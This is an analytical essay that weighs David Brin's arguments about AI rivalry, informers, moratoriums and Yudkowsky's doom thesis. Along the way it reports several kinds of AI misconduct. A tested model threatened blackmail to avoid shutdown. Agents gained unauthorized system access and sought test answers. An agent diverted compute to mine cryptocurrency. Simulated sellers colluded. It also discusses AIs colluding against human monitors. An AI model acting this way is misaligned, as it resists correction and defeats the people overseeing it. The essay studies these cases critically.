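Others have proposed the same general idea, though Brin often presents these ideas as his alone. In August 2026 he advertised an interview as offering perspectives on AI "you'll not find elsewhere", and he thought Anthropic's wording about its turf war was "almost lifted" from *AIlien Minds*. The debate proposal, which had AIs expose one another's errors, appeared five years before his *Wired* essay. Idowu and colleagues described leniency for informers, trust scores and expulsion in January 2026, two months before his book came out. In one version of the scheme by Leibo and colleagues, AIs that fail to monitor their peers can face collective probation.

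A narrower claim holds up better. In a debate, the reward is a training signal, and the AI needs neither property nor a lasting reputation. Brin was already insisting on both in 2023. Leibo and colleagues credit a similar argument to a 2024 article by Salib and Goldstein, who reasoned that nobody can deter an AI with nothing to lose. Research on AI informers is also sparse. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) identifies perhaps one article that really engages with enabling AIs to blow the whistle. That article tested how likely language models are to pass information to outsiders without their users' approval.

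### Blackmail and escaped agents

Brin also draws on news about AI, and he reads too much into two stories. In a widely reported test at Anthropic in 2025, a model threatened to reveal a fictitious affair to avoid being shut down. In May 2026 Brin called the episode "a bit of a red herring". He had frozen a frame of a *60 Minutes* broadcast, read the text on an office screen and concluded that the developer had accidentally prompted the blackmail.

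Arbel and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that AIs will attempt blackmail "under the right conditions". The researchers created those conditions on purpose, so the prompt was part of the test. But Brin has a point about the prompt's wording. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that sabotage for self-preservation almost vanished when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. The team added that businesses hardly ever use such language. A prompt can therefore make misconduct much more likely without containing a request for it, and a still from a television program cannot show that this prompt contained one.

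In August 2026 Brin wrote that AIs were already escaping from OpenAI, Anthropic and others to roam as free agents, "grabbing resources and reproducing". The claim about escapes has some basis, since Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. But gaining access to a system doesn't mean that a model goes on running there, and in the most serious case that Anderson discusses, the agents were trying to get the answers to the test they were taking.

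Brin's example of an AI grabbing resources, from May, was an agent that diverted computing power from its training to mine cryptocurrency. His example of reproduction was models that passed hidden traits to new models they were helping to train. Brin's argument against isolating AIs depends on cases where an escaped agent copies itself onto computers outside its developer's control, and neither example is such a case.

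## Brin's case against AI pauses, secrecy and predictions of doom, with the replies

Many people who share Brin's fear of uncontrolled AI want developers to stop, at least for a while. Brin thinks a moratorium, an agreed or imposed halt to some kind of AI development, would fail and could make things worse. He has also long argued with people who think a halt is the only way to survive.

### The case for a halt

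The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published that March. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They argued that labs were racing to build systems nobody could understand, predict or reliably control, and that unelected executives should not take such risks on everyone's behalf. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and imposed by governments if the labs were slow to act. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

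Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning the industry about superhuman AI for some twenty years, thought this was too little. In TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published on March 29, 2023, he argued that developers do not know how to make an AI care about people. He wrote that a superhuman AI that didn't care about people would still have uses for their atoms, and that they would lose any fight with it. Engineers could not learn from this failure as they usually do, because nobody would survive it. He thought making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more.

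Yudkowsky therefore proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the largest computer clusters and track every GPU, the type of chip used for training. They would also cap the computing power of each training run and lower the cap as training became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he argued, members should be willing to bomb it, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

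In 2025 he and Nate Soares, who had signed the open letter, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train AIs instead of designing them part by part, so nobody can specify the finished system's goals. By their reasoning, a careful company would be about as dangerous as a reckless one. They believe superhuman AI built by anything like present methods will almost certainly destroy humanity, a view Brin attacks as doom pessimism.

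### The Asilomar comparison

Brin answers the calls for a pause in an excerpt from *AIlien Minds*, published as Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*. He accepts that one scientific moratorium succeeded. In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms worried about creating dangerous microbes. They suspended some experiments for several months, then met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and agreed on safety procedures. Brin thinks these procedures worked for almost half a century because the important players were few, known, transparent and mature, and because their governments supported them.

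He sees none of these conditions in AI. Companies that expect trillions in profit will not all agree to stop, and neither will secret labs in Siberia or the Gobi desert. He adds that a forced halt would drive talent into such labs, much as McCarthyism drove the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen from the United States to China, where he advanced that country's missile program.

Qian is a poor comparison. American officials suspected him personally of communism, while rocket research went on without him. Under a moratorium, AI researchers would not be accused of anything and could still do other work at home. Those who left could take their knowledge with them, but they would also need a large supply of chips.

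In the excerpt, Brin is also careless about the petition he criticizes. He dates it to the first quarter of 2025 and lists Yudkowsky, Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as fervent advocates. Musk and Wozniak signed the March 2023 letter, as did Gary Marcus, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, whom Brin also names, so he almost certainly means that letter and has the year wrong. Yudkowsky refused to sign it. Brin may also have merged two petitions, because he says that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed one of them. Hinton is not among the prominent signatories listed on the 2023 letter, but he signed an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence.

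Brin makes a more serious mistake when he claims that Harris and Raskin cite no major moratorium that worked. The letter they signed lists four things that society has paused: human cloning, inheritable changes to human DNA, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. None of these halts was perfect. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. But the restraint on editing embryos largely held after that, so a moratorium can be useful even if someone breaks it.

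AI is a harder case because far more money depends on it. Much like Brin, the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that an effective moratorium would need every government and every computer company to comply. Yudkowsky agrees that a treaty relying on every country to volunteer would be hopeless, but he says a coalition could enforce the ban on outsiders, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. This approach wouldn't need every country's consent, but it could lead to war.

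### The slowdown proposals of 2026

Brin wrote that the necessary conditions for a pause were nowhere on the horizon. Within months of the book's publication, some had come closer to being met. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic said that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI. *The architecture of a pause* (Sloan, 2026) quotes its promise to help build systems for checking that other developers had stopped. In July, protesters in San Francisco marched from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) admired the elegance of their demand that each major lab's chief executive promise to pause if every other major lab credibly did so.

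On July 28 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) called the agreement among industry leaders striking, but expected international coordination to be a challenge.

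On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development. He warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Nvidia's chief executive had already dissented, and neither the US nor the Chinese government joined. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis was the most cautious of the supporters, but Brin's excerpt had cited him as doubting that a pause would work.

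| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Advanced AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few players | A modest number of laboratories | Four leading companies back a slowdown, but Brin counts about three dozen developers |
| Known | Yes | The leaders are, and any secret projects are not |
| Transparent | Mostly open academic science | Companies guard their models, and nobody has a full system for checking a halt |
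| Mature | Scientists limited their own work | Executives ask for limits while still competing |
| Government support | Yes | The White House pushed back and Beijing stayed out |

The missing government support matters most, because companies cannot bind competitors in another country, and mistrust makes that support harder to get. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share offering, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before its June statement. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, rejects doom pessimism and calls Yudkowsky's thesis "extremely incorrect", but as his title suggests, he also doubts that Amodei meant the slowdown to succeed.

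In November Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, so this plan falls well short of the 2023 letter. On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

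Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of its length. The estimate supports Brin's view that a halt means little unless nearly everyone joins. But it does not count whatever Anthropic learns about safety during the delay, and it is of little use for judging a delay that all the leading companies observed together.

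Readers have to infer what Brin thinks of these proposals from his earlier work. His November 21 post, *Mighty Cool Science Fiction News* (Brin, 2026), is about an award for the novelist Connie Willis, a new paperback by Nancy Kress and the television version of Asimov's *Foundation*. He would probably welcome evaluators inside the labs, because they make companies easier to watch, and object to any ban that pushed work out of sight.

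### Secret labs and sealed systems

Brin expects a pause to benefit the most secretive developers. He predicts that the dozen Wall Street trading houses whose secret AI research has long worried him would ignore a moratorium. He gives no evidence of how advanced their programs are. His suspicion is not absurd, since the Chinese lab DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, although it publishes its models. But trading houses in New York are subject to American law and buy chips from the same few suppliers as everyone else, so a government serious about a halt could inspect them much more easily than a lab in the Gobi.

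In his May 2026 update to the book, Brin adds another argument against stopping. He quotes a writer who says that defending against AI-powered attacks requires AI at the same level, so anyone who declines to use it is exposed. He also mentions Anthropic's Mythos, whose ability to find security flaws set off a worldwide scramble to repair or exploit them. If only law-abiding developers paused, attackers would gain on them. This is a strong objection to a halt by one country or company, but a weaker one to a halt that covered everybody, because the attackers' models would stop improving too.

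Brin's evolutionary argument against sealed systems is that the AIs that escape will be the ancestors of later ones. The argument depends on how many sealed systems exist. If each had a 1% chance of escaping in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one escape that year would be about 10% with 10 systems and about 63% with 100. These figures are invented, but they show why Brin expects some AI to get out eventually. They also give him a reason to want fewer powerful systems, which a moratorium could achieve.

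### The quarrel with Yudkowsky and Soares

Brin responded to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on May 17, 2025, about four months before it came out, so he was answering the title and Yudkowsky's earlier writing. He called Yudkowsky clever and said people should take the warning seriously. He then argued that trying to stop AI would cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. If AI is possible, Brin reasons, somebody could build it in a secret lab or a basement. Preventing that everywhere would take a dictatorship with total surveillance of the planet, which only AI could carry out. Either the dictator or a resistance movement would then hand control to the AI, and the result would be Skynet. Brin says China's leaders are already following this plan.

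Brin's claim that a ban would lead to total surveillance is the weak step in his argument. Yudkowsky proposed to watch chips and large clusters, which inspectors can count without advanced AI. Nobody was training the leading models in a basement, but basements could become a problem later. If a dangerous system needs 10,000 chips today and better methods halve that number every year, it would need about ten after ten years. Yudkowsky would keep lowering the cap on computing power to keep up, and inspectors would then have to enter more and more homes and offices. Brin's objection is therefore much stronger against a permanent moratorium than against one lasting a few years.

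Brin also compares the pessimists' reasoning to that of Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who sent Brin a draft of a book demanding an end to technological civilization. The comparison is unfair to Yudkowsky. He wants states to stop one technology by law, and his addenda to the *TIME* article distinguish lawful from unlawful force.

Brin adds that if superhuman AI always kills its makers, that might explain why we see no signs of other civilizations. But it would not explain why we see no signs of their AIs. Yudkowsky wrote that people could in principle survive creating such AI, given enough preparation and new science, so he does not hold that it is always lethal.

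Brin also complains that Yudkowsky cannot be persuaded even to consider rivalry among AIs as a fourth option. Yudkowsky had rejected a very similar idea three years earlier, in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that sufficiently intelligent AIs could tell whether a partner would keep a bargain by reasoning about its code. Humans could not join such bargains, because they can't read that code or offer their own minds for inspection. AIs that people had set against one another could then act together as if they were a single system.

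The bargain could be attractive because people can reward informers only with resources that people control. Suppose they control 1,000 units of computing power and offer 100 for exposing a plot. Two AIs that seized everything and split it would get 500 each. If a failed plot earned them nothing, joining it would have a higher expected return than informing whenever the chance of success was above 20%. With a weaker AI or better defenses, that chance might be close to zero, and Brin's reward would work. The scheme therefore seems most useful and reliable before AIs can overpower everyone else.

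Brin partly conceded the point in August 2026, when he wrote that AI agents can collaborate if they have "prey that all of them can share in attacking". Humanity could be that prey. He relies on well-chosen incentives to prevent this, but the people setting those incentives would need to remain able to offer the AIs more than the AIs could take. The simulated sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment colluded without being superhuman or reading one another's code.

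*Should AI Be Open?*, an older essay on the Future of Life Institute's website, where the pause letter also appears, disputes a related hope that many AIs would be safer than one because the others could counteract a bad one. It objects that both sides keep discussing who will "use" a superintelligence, when no one should expect to have usable control over the first one. This criticism applies less to Brin, who does not assume lasting human control, than to companies that promise to keep their AIs obedient.

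Brin and Yudkowsky differ most over whether people will be able to learn from mistakes. Brin relies on criticism to correct errors, which works only if somebody survives them. He expects some AIs to go wrong and others to catch them, which is plausible if many AIs of similar ability improve together and early failures are small. Yudkowsky expects nobody to survive the first serious failure. If one system moved far ahead of its rivals, they could not correct it, and Brin's scheme would fail for the same reason he gives against Skynet.

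### Could rivals verify a pause?

Brin's principles suggest mutual inspection as a way to enforce a moratorium, though he has not proposed it. He treats transparency as something the biologists of 1975 happened to have and AI developers lack, but elsewhere he insists that institutions can create it. If rival labs inspected one another's data centers, they might create some of the transparency that a pause requires.

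Inspectors could deter cheating without catching every violation. Suppose a lab values a pause by everyone at 3, a race at 2, and racing secretly while the others have stopped at 4. If the others catch it in time, they resume racing and it gets 2. With a probability *d* of being caught, cheating is worth 4 − 2*d* on average, so the lab does better to honor the pause when *d* is above one half. If a secret lead were worth 10, cheating would be worth 10 − 8*d*, and inspectors would have to catch more than seven violations out of eight.

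Rival labs would have a strong motive to look for cheating, because one lab's cheating would hurt the others. Members of a price-fixing cartel, by contrast, all profit from silence. Employees could help too, especially with a reward like Brin's Henchman's Prize, and the July letter suggests that many might be willing. The marchers' demand for a conditional promise fits this arrangement well, since Brin's warning about driving talent away concerns a "coerced or resented suspension", and a lab that agreed to stop only if others stopped would be less likely to resent the halt.

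Labs would still worry about losing trade secrets to the inspectors. Checks on chips and electricity use would expose fewer secrets than access to the models, but they might miss a forbidden training run disguised as ordinary work. Rivals can also inspect only the sites they know about. Finding a secret government project would require the kind of chip tracking Yudkowsky proposed, along with cooperation from the US and Chinese governments.

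### The optimists

In *Ah, the Unabomber*, Brin criticizes both the pessimistic and the "pollyanna" views of AI as simplistic. His older essay "Singularities and Nightmares", whose subtitle refers to extremes of optimism and pessimism about the human future, makes a similar complaint. It considers four futures: self-destruction, a good singularity, a bad one, and a retreat from technological progress. A permanent ban on advanced AI would be a form of retreat. *Singularity visions* (2009), a blog post introducing Brin as a guest writer, says he thought a singularity was likely but not inevitable, and impossible to describe in advance.

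In *Sci fi warnings and optimism calling*, Brin (2016) says that a sane person uses both complaint and confidence. Eager complainers find the dangers, and confident people then cooperate or compete to deal with them. By this standard Yudkowsky has done the complainer's job very well, so Brin's mockery of him as Chicken Little is hard to reconcile with the value Brin places on critics.

In October 2025 Brin published his harshest attack on the optimists, *AI ‘optimists’ who are down on us* (Brin, 2025). Its target is the "dark enlightenment", a movement that wants to replace democracy with an all-powerful monarch who runs the state like a chief executive. He says that some of the technology billionaires investing heavily in AI have joined it. In his view, they hope that AI will make them immortal and that a caste system will keep immortality from everyone else. He is mostly guessing at their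 motives, and he says little about whether their AI would be safe. His objection follows from the rest of his work, because nobody could criticize such a monarch and get an error corrected.

In the post, Brin also criticized the investor Peter Thiel, who had given private lectures about the Antichrist the month before. Thiel's candidates for the Antichrist included Yudkowsky, for supporting moratoriums, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the ways AI could go wrong. This put Brin on the same side as the pessimists. Thiel feared world government, but Brin defended a loose planetary confederation of free citizens and sovereign nations under basic, transparent laws. Such a confederation could send inspectors to data centers without becoming the dictatorship he warned about in May, though he did not suggest that it should regulate AI.
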